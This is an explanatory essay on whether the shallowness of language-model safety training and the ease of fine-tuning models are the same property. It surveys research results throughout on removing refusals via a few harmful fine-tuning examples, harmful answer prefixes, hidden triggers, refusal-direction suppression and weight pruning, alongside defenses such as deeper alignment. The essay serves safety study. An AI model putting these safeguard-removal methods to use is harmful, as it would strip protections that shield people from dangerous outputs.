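# Whether shallow safety and easy customization are one property of language models

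## The claim and the background it needs

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by training on a vast amount of it. Developers train most of these models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with malware, before releasing them to the public. Users can then adapt a model to a new job with little data and computing power. Removing its refusals takes just as little. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave the best-known demonstration in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, using ten training examples at a cost of less than 20 cents.

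Some researchers think shallow safety and easy customization are the same property. If they are right, protecting a model against harmful training will always make it less adaptable, however it is designed. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), nobody can recall such a model after its release, and its safeguards are easier to remove.

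### Training, fine-tuning and the loss landscape

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength called a weight, and the model's behaviour depends on billions of these weights. Training changes the weights to improve the model's outputs.

Developers train language models in stages. During pretraining, they feed the network billions or trillions of pieces of text and other content, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but does not respond in a consistent way. It may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. Post-training makes the model usable. This includes safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Developers do it partly by having the model imitate sample answers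 and partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer and penalises others.

From here on, fine-tuning means further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. It is harmful if the data train the model to behave harmfully, and benign otherwise. A user can download a model and fine-tune it on their own machines, or upload a dataset to a provider that runs the training and does not release the weights.

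Every stage relies on a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are on the training data. For fine-tuning, Qi and colleagues write it as

Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Each training example i consists of a standing instruction sᵢ, a user's request uᵢ and a target answer aᵢ. The starting model has weights θ, and fine-tuning changes them by Δθ. The sum is small when the fine-tuned model assigns a high probability to the target answers. It has no term for safety, so its form is the same whether the examples involve French lessons or crimes.

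The usual way to lower the loss is gradient descent. At each step the computer works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight (the gradient) and moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it:

new weights = old weights − α × gradient

The step size α sets how far they move.

We can picture the loss as height. If a model had only two weights, each setting of them would be a point on a map, and the losses at those points would form a hilly surface called the loss landscape. Gradient descent moves downhill on this surface. Real models have billions of weights, but the same terms apply, including curvature, which is how sharply the surface bends in a given direction. Each dataset has its own landscape over the same map. Safety training leaves a model low in the landscape of the safety data, but the same point can be on a steep slope in the landscape of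 someone else's data, where a few steps of gradient descent change the model a great deal.

### The observation behind the claim

Qi and colleagues worked with two models from 2023: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could fine-tune only through OpenAI's paid service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights Meta had published. To measure safety, they collected 330 harmful requests, thirty for each of eleven categories that the companies' usage policies forbid. They used a third model, GPT-4, to grade every answer from 1 to 5 (most harmful). The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that received a 5.

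They then fine-tuned both models and repeated the test. Some runs used 10, 50 or 100 openly harmful requests paired with compliant answers, none of which appeared in the test. Other runs used the ordinary public datasets Alpaca and Dolly, which contain everyday instructions and answers, and for Llama-2 also LLaVA-Instruct, which adds images. The rates below come from the paper's conference version (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2024). The starting rates differ slightly because each dataset came with its own standing instruction.

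| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca (benign) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (benign) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (benign) | not applicable | 0% → 18.8% |

Another set of ten examples contained nothing toxic and only trained the models to obey. It raised the rate to as much as 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% for Llama-2.

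Safety tuning had used thousands or millions of data points, while the fine-tuning run on Llama-2 used ten harmful examples and five gradient steps. The fine-tuned models still performed well on benign tasks, in a few cases slightly better than before, so whatever the harmful examples had removed was fairly specific to refusal.

Fine-tuning on benign data did less damage, and the damage was uneven across the eleven categories and varied with the training settings. Mixing 500 safety examples into Alpaca lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, still far above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues offered two possible causes and did not choose between them. The model may forget its safety training while it learns other things, or the goals of being helpful and being harmless may inherently conflict. The difference matters because better training might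 fix forgetting, but an inherent conflict would limit what training could achieve.

Both models are long out of date, the grading rested mainly on one automated judge, and OpenAI heard of the results before publication and may have changed its service since. The pattern has lasted, though. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, treat the loss of safety under routine fine-tuning as an established fact. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by the UK AI Security Institute that a few dozen examples and a matter of minutes were still enough to defeat the protections then available. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, state the general position that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, and that a defence can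 at most make this laborious. The dispute is therefore about whether a developer can make harmful fine-tuning harder without also making benign fine-tuning harder.

### The argument in four premises

Researchers suspected before the 2023 experiments that models that are easier to customize are also easier to make harmful. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) observed in *Self-Destructing Models* that large pretrained models lower the cost of harmful and beneficial systems "indiscriminately". In *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023) similarly noted that cheaper fine-tuning methods help both people adapting models to minority languages and people planning attacks. Qi and colleagues called few-shot learning, the ability to pick up a task from a handful of examples, both an advantage and a weakness. The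 strongest wording is in a Stanford University policy brief from January 2024, *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, which shares most of its authors with the Qi paper. In it, Henderson, Qi and colleagues (2024) described the customization features that companies sell as "fundamentally at odds" with the models' safety guardrails, and told policymakers to account for a trade-off between the two.

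None of these authors sets the argument out step by step. Four premises are enough to carry it:

1. Models adapt cheaply because the abilities a new task needs are already present.
2. Safety training is itself such a small change.
3. One small change can reverse another.
4. Useful and harmful learning use the same parts of the model.

Therefore, whatever blocks harmful learning blocks useful learning too.

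Good measurements support premise 1. It is close to what researchers call the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that a model gets nearly all its knowledge from pretraining and that post-training mostly brings this knowledge to the surface. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) quantified this idea using the length of the shortest program that, given a model's weights, reaches a certain score on a task. For the pretrained model Olmo3-32B, they found a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) that raised its accuracy on grade-school mathematics to 72.2%. Without such help, none of the three pretrained models they tried scored above 29.6%. When they started from a smaller Olmo3 model with random weights, nothing they tried got past 1.1%, so the ability came from pretraining. However, getting the best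 attainable score out of a pretrained model sometimes took programs of several gigabytes. They also didn't measure refusal, so their results leave premise 2 open.

That premise is less secure than its popularity suggests. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) sums up the literature with the phrase "shallow and cheaply reversible", and people often treat the ease of reversal as proof of shallowness. Henderson and colleagues have a better argument in the Stanford brief. Their fine-tuned models complied with kinds of request that the training examples had never covered, which suggests that fine-tuning had removed a guardrail and exposed behaviour that was there all along. Still, removing something is generally easier than building it, so easy removal is weak evidence about how much was removed. Safety training used a large amount of data, so "shallow" must refer to something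 else (a few output words, a small movement of the weights, a thin layer of internal processing), and a model can be shallow in one of these senses and deep in another. *Represented but misread* (2026) gives another reason for caution, because post-training had altered early-layer weights in the models tested there and changed how they processed a text, well beyond a change of output format. That result is about post-training in general and may not apply to refusal.

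Undoing safety training may be slow even if the training moved the weights only a short distance. Reversing that movement would undo the training, and the distance is the same in both directions, which makes premise 3 look like arithmetic. But a person who fine-tunes a model usually follows the slope of the loss on their own data, and their speed depends on how strongly the outputs respond to each weight as well as on the distance. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) makes this point about real networks, where two models can reveal the same information at release and yet change differently once training starts.

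The claim depends on premise 4. The first three premises explain why safety is easy to remove, but not what would be lost by fixing that. The 2023 experiments give mixed evidence on this premise. Fine-tuning on harmful examples eliminated refusals and left ordinary skills intact, which suggests that the two are at least partly separate. But fine-tuning on the Alpaca and Dolly datasets, which teach nothing harmful, also weakened refusals, as one would expect if ordinary learning changes some of the weights that refusal depends on.

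### Three readings of the claim

People who hold that cheap adaptation and fragile safety go together can mean quite different things by it.

On the strongest reading, shallow safety and easy customization are the same property. Both terms describe how quickly a model's weights respond to new data, and which one we use depends on whether we like the data. The phrase "fundamentally at odds" suggests this reading. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) comes close to it with a theory of the limits on raising capability through fine-tuning while keeping safety. In that theory, however, the trade-off depends on how similar the datasets are, how much their contexts overlap and the shape of the safety landscape, so it is weaker than an identity.

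A more moderate reading is that shallow safety and easy customization have a common cause. Pretraining gives the model abilities, and those abilities make both quick adaptation and quick loss of safety possible. Qi and colleagues' remark about few-shot learning fits best with this reading. A developer who removed the common cause would lose both effects, but could still try to intervene at a later step that leads only to harmful use.

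The connection may instead be a mere correlation that arises from how developers happen to train models, and a different design could break it. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kwak, Alssum and colleagues (2025) argue for something like this in the benign case. In their tests, poor choices of training settings, "rather than inherent trade-offs", often caused the safety problems, and better settings reduced the share of unsafe answers. For the harmful case, Henderson and colleagues proposed in 2022 models that impede adaptation to harmful tasks but remain as trainable as before on desirable ones, which also requires that the connection can be broken.

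A single model that made harmful fine-tuning much harder, and benign fine-tuning no harder, would refute the claim that the two properties are identical. Failed attempts to build such a model could never prove that claim, though a long run of failures would make a correlation less plausible. A common cause is more difficult to distinguish from a correlation, because both allow a developer to block harmful fine-tuning without hindering benign fine-tuning. They differ mainly in how much of the model the developer would have to rebuild to do so.

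### A toy example

We can see what premise 4 does in a model with just two weights. Harmful fine-tuning has to move one of them, the safety coordinate, to undo the refusals. The other weight has nothing to do with safety. Each weight starts at a distance of 1 from the value that minimizes the fine-tuning loss, and the loss along each is half the square of the remaining distance. The loss surface is therefore a round bowl with curvature 1 in both directions.

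Gradient descent on such a bowl has an exact solution. As *Why Momentum Really Works*, an explainer in the online journal Distill, derives it, every step multiplies the remaining gap along a coordinate by 1 − αλ, where α is the step size and λ the curvature. The coordinates do not influence each other. After k steps the gap is

(1 − αλ)ᵏ

With a step size of 0.1, each step leaves 90% of the gap. After 22 steps, 0.9²² ≈ 0.098 of it remains, so harmful fine-tuning has closed 90% of the distance, and the loss, which is proportional to the square of the remaining distance, has fallen by 99%. If the developer cuts the step size along the safety coordinate to 0.001, each step leaves 99.9% of the gap, and closing 90% of it takes about 2,300 steps. The distance is the same, but fine-tuning is about a hundred times slower, so premise 3 can be true of distances even if it is false of the number of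 steps needed to cover them.

A developer cannot control the step size used by someone who has downloaded the weights. But the formula contains only the product αλ, so flattening the bowl along the safety coordinate to a curvature of 0.01 while leaving the step size at 0.1 has the same effect as reducing the step size. An attacker can respond with bigger steps, but only up to a limit, because training diverges once the step size times the steepest curvature exceeds 2.

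If a benign user's task has to move the safety coordinate, training on their own dataset also takes about 2,300 steps, so the protection slows them as much as it slows an attacker. If the task uses only the other coordinate, training takes 22 steps and the protection doesn't slow them. The first three premises are the same in both cases, so whether protecting the model makes it harder to customize depends on premise 4.

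Protection may slow only part of the learning on a benign task. Suppose a tenth of the task's initial loss lies along the safety coordinate and nine tenths along the other. After 22 steps, a little over 10% of the loss remains, compared with 1% in an unprotected model, and the remainder then falls very slowly. That would be acceptable for many purposes, but not for a user who needs the last few points of accuracy.

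The bowl's coordinates stay separate throughout training. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that real models lack this guarantee: the first updates from an unrelated task may be at right angles to the directions that matter for safety, but gradient descent does not preserve the right angle, and later updates can drift into those directions. If so, a developer who checks for overlap only at the start of fine-tuning may find none and still lose the model's refusals later in the run.

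## What shallow safety means

Researchers call a model's safety shallow for at least four reasons. Its refusals may depend on the first few words of the answer, on a small share of the weights, or on a few directions in its internal representations, or further training may remove them quickly. People often treat these as the same. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), for instance, counts both a concentration of changes in early words and a small shift in decision directions as support for one hypothesis. Anyone with access to the released model can check for the first three properties, but measuring how quickly training removes refusals requires training the model further. Experiments are needed to find out whether the first three predict the fourth.

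### The first few output tokens

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each one based on the request and everything written so far. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), several of whom worked on the 2023 fine-tuning experiments, call safety shallow if safety training mainly changes the model's choice of the first few output tokens.

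Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful test requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Base models, which have had no safety training, also gave far fewer harmful answers when the first words of a refusal were supplied for them. Without a supplied opening, the Llama-2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the answer had to start with "I cannot fulfill", the rate fell to 5.4%. The same opening reduced the rate for Google's Gemma-7B from 85.4% to 2.7%. Both models had already learned in pretraining that a text that starts as a refusal usually continues as one.

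Every request in this test was harmful. A model that opened every answer with "I cannot fulfill" would be safe but useless. To be useful as well, a chat model has to tell harmful requests from harmless ones before it writes the first token. Safety that affects only the first few tokens of the output may therefore depend on a good deal of processing.

Qi and colleagues then compared base and chat models token by token. They gave both models the same harmful answers, which a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo had written, and measured at each position k how far the models' predictions for the next token differed. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

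D(k) = Σᵥ p_chat(v) · log [ p_chat(v) / p_base(v) ]

The sum is over every token v in the vocabulary, and both probabilities are conditioned on the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the answer. D(k) is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. For both Llama-2 and Gemma, D(k) was much higher at the first few tokens of a harmful answer than at later ones, where the chat model's predictions were close to the base model's.

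However, the comparison covers all of post-training, not just the safety part. The paper also cites 2024 work in which Lin and colleagues found the same fading outside safety, so the early concentration may be a general feature of post-training.

### Why training settles on the opening

The probability of a harmful answer is a product:

P(whole answer) = P(first token) × P(the rest, given the first token)

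Training can make the product zero by reducing the first factor to zero, even if the second stays at 1. Qi and colleagues argue that the usual training methods do little to reduce the second factor. People who write sample answers don't begin with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, and once these reliably open with a refusal, it rarely penalizes the later parts of a harmful answer.

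Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add an explanation based on the gradient. If a model gives probability p to the correct next token, the gradient of the usual loss, −log p, with respect to that token's score has size 1 − p. The first word of a refusal is unlikely under the base model, so the gradient there is close to 1. After "I cannot fulfill your", the next word may be nearly certain, and at p = 0.99 the gradient is only 0.01. They prove more generally that if the base model gives each later token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its predictions there is smaller than a constant times √(2ε). In the Llama models they measured, the probability rose steeply after the opening, but they describe values of around 0.5 as already high for ordinary language. At 0.5 the gradient is still half its maximum size, so the effect in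 real models must be milder than in the theorem. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also attributes the shallowness to weak training signals at later positions.

This weakness is easy to expose by starting a harmful answer for the model. Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases when given the first five tokens of such an answer, and in 57.0% when given the first forty. Newer models have the same problem. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues found in *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) that a harmful opening of 25 tokens cut refusals from nearly 100% to below 10% in the models they plotted, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, released in 2025.

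### Making safety deeper

Qi and colleagues tried to fix this by training the model on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, they trained it to refuse from the start. The rest of the time, they gave it the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer and trained it to switch to the refusal mid-sentence. They also trained it on ordinary instructions paired with its own earlier answers, which preserved its other behaviour. After this training, the model's divergence from the base model stayed high much further into harmful answers.

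The table gives the share of harmful answers before and after this extra training. In the lower six rows, both versions also went through the same fine-tuning before the test.

| Test | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Deepened version |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful opening, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Harmful opening, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adversarially optimized text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |
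| Fine-tuned to be fully obedient | 79.5% | 53.9% |
| Fine-tuned with a hidden trigger, trigger present | 90.9% | 80.0% |
| Fine-tuned on dialogue summaries (benign) | 23.4% | 2.1% |
| Fine-tuned on database queries (benign) | 15.4% | 3.8% |
| Fine-tuned on school mathematics (benign) | 3.3% | 0.9% |

Deepening nearly closed the gap it was designed to close, and it helped a lot when the fine-tuning was benign. It helped somewhat against harmful fine-tuning, but the model still gave harmful answers to more than half of harmful requests, so for practical purposes it had lost its safety. The comparison does not separate the effect of depth from that of the extra safety training, which might have protected the model a little on its own. The paper's other proposal, a fine-tuning objective that holds the first tokens steady, works only if the provider controls the training.

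The deepening hardly changed the model's utility. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, went from 51.8% to 49.5%, and its scores on five other benchmarks moved by little more than a point at most. The deepened model also learned the three benign tasks about as well as the original, scoring 52.4, 99.0 and 42.0 after fine-tuning, against 51.7, 99.1 and 41.7. So if "shallow" refers to output tokens, safety became less shallow here with no visible loss of customizability. The evidence covers only one small model and three tasks, but even one such case shouldn't occur if the two properties are strictly identical.

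The added depth extended about as far as the training examples. A model trained on harmful openings of up to five tokens gave harmful responses 3.0% of the time after a five-token opening, but 41.8% of the time after forty tokens. The model trained on openings of up to 100 tokens still resisted at 160, with 6.7% harmful responses. Zhang and colleagues tested at 500 tokens, where a Gemma-2 model deepened by the same method refused only 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the test set. Without this deepening, the model almost never refused.

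Divergence also shows only how much two models differ, not which one is safer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) uses a signed measure instead. For each token of an unsafe answer, it subtracts the log-probability under the safety-trained model from the log-probability under the untrained one, so a positive number means that the safety-trained model is less likely to produce the token. A staged training schedule raised the average at positions 20 to 100 from 3.3 under baseline training to 9.0. If the logarithms are natural, a typical unsafe token went from about 27 times less likely than in the untrained model to about 8,000 times less likely. The baseline average is well above zero, so baseline training already had some effect deep in the answer.

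Two 2026 papers raise doubts about measuring shallowness by distance from the start of the output. Lyu and colleagues showed that a short harmful passage in the middle of a long refusal can turn the rest of the answer harmful, so a model can refuse for many tokens and still fail. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that writes an assessment of the request, then a decision, then a reply. Safety training changed this model's predictions most around the decision, some way into the output, and overwriting the decision made the reply safer or less safe, depending on the new decision. The model's safety still depended heavily on a short stretch of text, though no longer on the opening words.

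### A small share of the weights

Work on weights began with experiments on two Llama-2 chat models that are now mainly of historical interest. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) scored how much each weight contributed to refusals and to ordinary tasks, and found that about 3% of the weights mattered only for refusals. Removing these raised the share of harmful requests that the 7-billion-parameter model failed to refuse from zero to over 90%, while its average accuracy on six ordinary tasks stayed above 50%, compared with 58% before.

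They also did comparable damage to safety by removing ranks, the simple components that add up to each table of weights in a network. The tables they studied had 4,096 ranks each, and they removed fewer than 100, or about 2.5%.

The 3% figure covers only weights that serve safety and little else, but safety also depends on weights that ordinary tasks need. A system can fail when one part is removed even if it consists of many others. A better test is to transplant the part and see whether the behaviour comes with it. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) did this with neurons, the units that the weights connect. Copying the activity of about 20,000 neurons from a model trained on human preferences into a version without that training recovered over 90% of the safety performance. These neurons were 5.7% of the total in Llama-2, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma, and random sets of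 the same size did significantly worse. So a small set of neurons can account for most of what one stage of safety training added, at least in these models. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reasonably concludes that such localization supports the idea that some refusal behaviour is modular, but does not show that safety as a whole is a filter attached at the end.

If safety were easy to undo because it rests on a few weights, freezing those weights should protect it. Wei and colleagues froze the most safety-relevant weights and then fine-tuned the model on ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. With nothing frozen, the model failed to refuse 94% of harmful requests after training on 100 examples. With 67% of the weights frozen, far more than the critical 3%, it still failed to refuse 89%. Freezing helped appreciably only with ten examples, when it reduced the rate from 53% to 23%.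 The small share of weights therefore cannot be the main reason fine-tuning undoes safety so quickly. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways that bypass the original safety mechanism.

### A few directions in the representations

While a model processes text, each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers for each token. We can treat this list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is then a particular pattern of change in the numbers. Researchers often find that a direction corresponds to something recognizable, such as the sentiment or language of a text.

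In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported such a direction for refusal in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Suppressing it made the models stop refusing most harmful requests, with little effect on their other abilities. Strengthening it made them refuse harmless requests, such as a question about the benefits of yoga. Suppression worked much less well on the Llama-2 models when they ran with their default system prompt, so even in 2024 "a single direction" was a slight simplification.

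Later work has revised the picture without overturning it. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by gradient descent and found whole cones of them. A cone here is the set of all combinations

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least zero and not all of them zero,

where the b's are directions at right angles to one another and every r in the set controls refusal. They also found that two directions at right angles can still influence each other, because later layers mix them. Even under a stricter test, which requires that intervening on one direction leave the other unaffected, several refusal directions remained.

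In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared eleven kinds of refusal and non-compliance, including refusals of hate speech, of requests beyond the model's abilities and of questions with missing information. On Gemma-2-9B, each kind had its own direction, and the cosine similarity between directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means identical and 0 means at right angles). Yet strengthening any of the eleven raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests in much the same way, and the choice of direction mostly affected the style of the refusal. Suppressing the safety direction removed safety refusals, but the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond its abilities.

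So refusal has more internal structure than the 2024 result suggested, and simple interventions remove most of it. For the question of shallowness, the separation between recognizing harm and refusing may matter more than the exact number of directions. *Minionese* (2026) summarizes 2025 work by Zhao and colleagues that found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. Some attacks suppressed the refusal while the model's internal state still marked the request as harmful. In such cases the output is no longer safe, but much of what the safety relied on is intact.

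### Whether the senses coincide

In the remaining sense, safety is shallow if it is easy to undo, which we can measure by the examples, training steps or computing power needed. Llama-2-7B-Chat's safety was very shallow by this measure. In tests by Qi and colleagues, fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps and to 87.9% after six. The loss and the gradients were largest at the first few tokens, and the model's predictions changed most there. This is good evidence that token depth and ease of undoing are connected in an ordinary chat model.

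However, a model can be easy to customize even when its safety is not shallow. Zhang and colleagues took a Gemma-2 model whose safety had been deepened and fine-tuned it on the benign Alpaca data. Before fine-tuning, the model refused about 90% of the time when 100 tokens of a harmful answer were already in place. After 50 steps, it refused 10% of the time.

That seems to conflict with the table above, where a deepened Llama-2 model lost almost no safety after benign fine-tuning. But the Llama-2 model was tested on plain requests, for which a refusal in the opening words is enough, while the Gemma-2 model had to recover from a harmful answer already under way. Perhaps benign fine-tuning weakens the added depth before it weakens the opening refusals. The models and datasets also differed, so this is only a guess.

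In the same experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to detect harmful answers from the model's hidden states at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. After 1,000 steps of benign fine-tuning, it still caught more than 99% of the harmful answers. After harmful fine-tuning, it caught about 90% on Gemma-2 and nearly all on Llama-2. The models had largely stopped refusing, but the classifier could still use their hidden states to distinguish harmful text from harmless text. This suggests that fine-tuning mainly breaks the connection between recognizing harmful text and refusing. It doesn't show that safety survived, because the researchers supplied the classifier, the signal may reflect a general knowledge of what harmful text looks like, and anyone who holds the weights can run the model without the classifier.

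Damaged safety can also be easy to repair. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), fine-tuning raised a model's rate of harmful responses from 0% to 96%. The researchers had earlier extracted a simple component of the model's alignment, and adding it back restored safety without retraining. Fine-tuning had evidently disrupted something simple enough to store separately and put back.

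### The risk of circularity

If "shallow" just means "easily undone by training", part of the claim that shallow safety and easy customization are one property is true by definition. Answering harmful requests is a task, so a model that can learn any task with little training can also learn that one with little training. A model that resists harmful fine-tuning is therefore not easy to train on every task.

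Nobody needs a model that can learn every task. Definitions can't settle whether a model that resists learning harmful tasks must also resist learning useful ones, and neither can another demonstration that ten examples can remove a model's refusals.

The explanation can also be circular. Someone may say that fine-tuning removes safety easily because the safety is shallow, and then cite the easy removal as evidence that it is shallow. Avoiding this requires measuring shallowness on the model as released, without any harmful fine-tuning, and then testing whether the measure predicts how long the safety lasts. Token depth, the share of safety-critical weights, and the number of refusal directions are all such measures. Their record so far is mixed. Extending safety to later tokens gave limited protection from harmful training, and locking the critical weights gave very little.

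A more general candidate is program length, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues used to define the superficial alignment hypothesis precisely. The length of the shortest program that turns a base model into one that refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones would measure how much safety training has to add. Using the shortest program that turns a refusing model into a compliant one would make the definition circular again, because a handful of training examples and the code to train on them already form a short program of that kind. Even the first measure leaves out the time needed to find the program, which can be long even when the program is short, and the number of training steps an attacker needs when using gradient descent.

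## What makes a model easy to customize

"Customizable", like "shallow", is a loose term. We can measure how easily a model learns a task by how many training examples or steps it needs, or by how many of its parameters have to change. We can also measure its final score on the task and how much of its earlier skill it keeps. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) raised the accuracy of the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on grade-school mathematics from 76% to 91% by training only 13 numbers (26 bytes). The model was very easy to customize if ease is measured by how few numbers need training. But the training went through about 7,500 problems three times and sampled four answers per problem each time, roughly 90,000 answers in all, which would be demanding for someone short of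 data or computing power.

A model's performance as released is also a poor guide to its performance after fine-tuning. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, pretrained some models with the usual step size, which shrinks towards the end of training, and others with a step size that stayed constant after a short warm-up. At eight billion weights, the constant-step model scored 0.8 points below its best rival before fine-tuning and 1.1 points above the best one afterwards. At one billion weights, it went from 1.7 points below to 0.3 above.

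Of the measures of easy customization, keeping old skills is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that shallow safety and easy customization are one property, because refusing harmful requests is itself an old skill. If a company fine-tunes a model on French lessons and the model stops refusing harmful requests, the customization has failed, just as it would have if the model had forgotten arithmetic. On this measure, shallow safety makes a model harder to customize. Anyone who defends the claim must therefore mean something narrower by easy customization, such as how quickly a model learns new behaviour.

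### How few numbers a task needs

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, wanted to know why a few thousand examples are enough to tune hundreds of millions of weights. They restricted fine-tuning to updates of the form

θ = θ₀ + Pz

Here θ₀ stands for the pretrained weights, z is a short list of d numbers, and P is a fixed random table that converts z into a change to every weight. Training adjusts only z, which starts at zero, so the model starts out unchanged. Changing one number in z shifts all the weights along a fixed random direction.

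The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest d that gives a satisfactory result, which by convention means 90% of the score that ordinary fine-tuning reaches. If changing all the weights gives 85% accuracy, the target is 76.5%.

For RoBERTa-Large and a list of 1,000 numbers, the table P would fill 1.42 terabytes, so the team used a structured random transform that a computer can calculate as needed. They also let the size of the change vary from layer to layer. The results table shows the team's estimates of intrinsic dimension for four models on two yes-or-no tasks. All four models are small and old by today's standards.

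| Model | Spotting paraphrases (about 3,700 training pairs) | Spotting duplicate questions (about 363,000 training pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

The directions were random, so better-chosen ones might need even fewer numbers. But 90% of the full score is a modest target, because guessing gets about half of balanced yes-or-no questions right. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that the last few points can require far more information.

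The intrinsic dimension of a task, meaning how many numbers must be tuned for a model to learn it, depends on the model's pretraining. Researchers trained a RoBERTa-Base model from scratch for 200,000 steps and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks every 10,000 steps. It fell throughout, although pretraining never used data from those tasks, and it was higher for harder tasks. Across a range of published models, larger ones needed fewer numbers for the same task, but the models also differed in training method, so the comparison wasn't controlled. Both results still support the argument's first premise, that models adapt with few changes because pretraining has already supplied most of what a new task needs.

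The 13-number result extends this to modern models, but Morris and colleagues got it with reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct final answers. When they trained 13 numbers to imitate sample solutions instead, accuracy reached only 83%. With 120 numbers, reinforcement learning reached 95% and imitation 84%. They think imitation does worse because a sample solution contains many irrelevant details that the model has to absorb along with the useful part, while a right-or-wrong reward carries little information but nearly all of it is relevant. Most of the harmful fine-tuning experiments described so far used imitation, so this result doesn't show that 13 numbers would be enough for them.

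Larger models again needed fewer trained numbers. Qwen models needed about ten times fewer than Llama models, perhaps because Qwen's pretraining had included similar problems. On six mathematics benchmarks, training 13 numbers raised the larger Qwen model's average from 40.3 to 50.1, and full fine-tuning raised it to 55.2. Morris and colleagues, who tested only mathematics, suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training mainly changed its style, for instance by making answers longer.

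Neither team measured refusals. Getting a model to stop refusing has its own intrinsic dimension, which is presumably low in an ordinary chat model, but the definition doesn't link it to the intrinsic dimension for French lessons.

### Low-rank adaptation

People who fine-tune on a budget rarely use random directions. A common choice is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves a table of weights W fixed and adds the product of two thin tables:

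W′ = W + BA

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and the rank is 8, the sizes that *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses as an example. Then B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they contain

8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536

numbers to train, compared with 4,096² = 16,777,216 in W. That is 0.39%. The price is that the update can respond to only eight patterns in the layer's input and add only eight patterns to its output.

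This is enough for many tasks. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, *LoRA* (2021) reports training 10,000 times fewer weights than full fine-tuning and using a third of the memory, with results as good or better. The customized model also runs as fast as the original.

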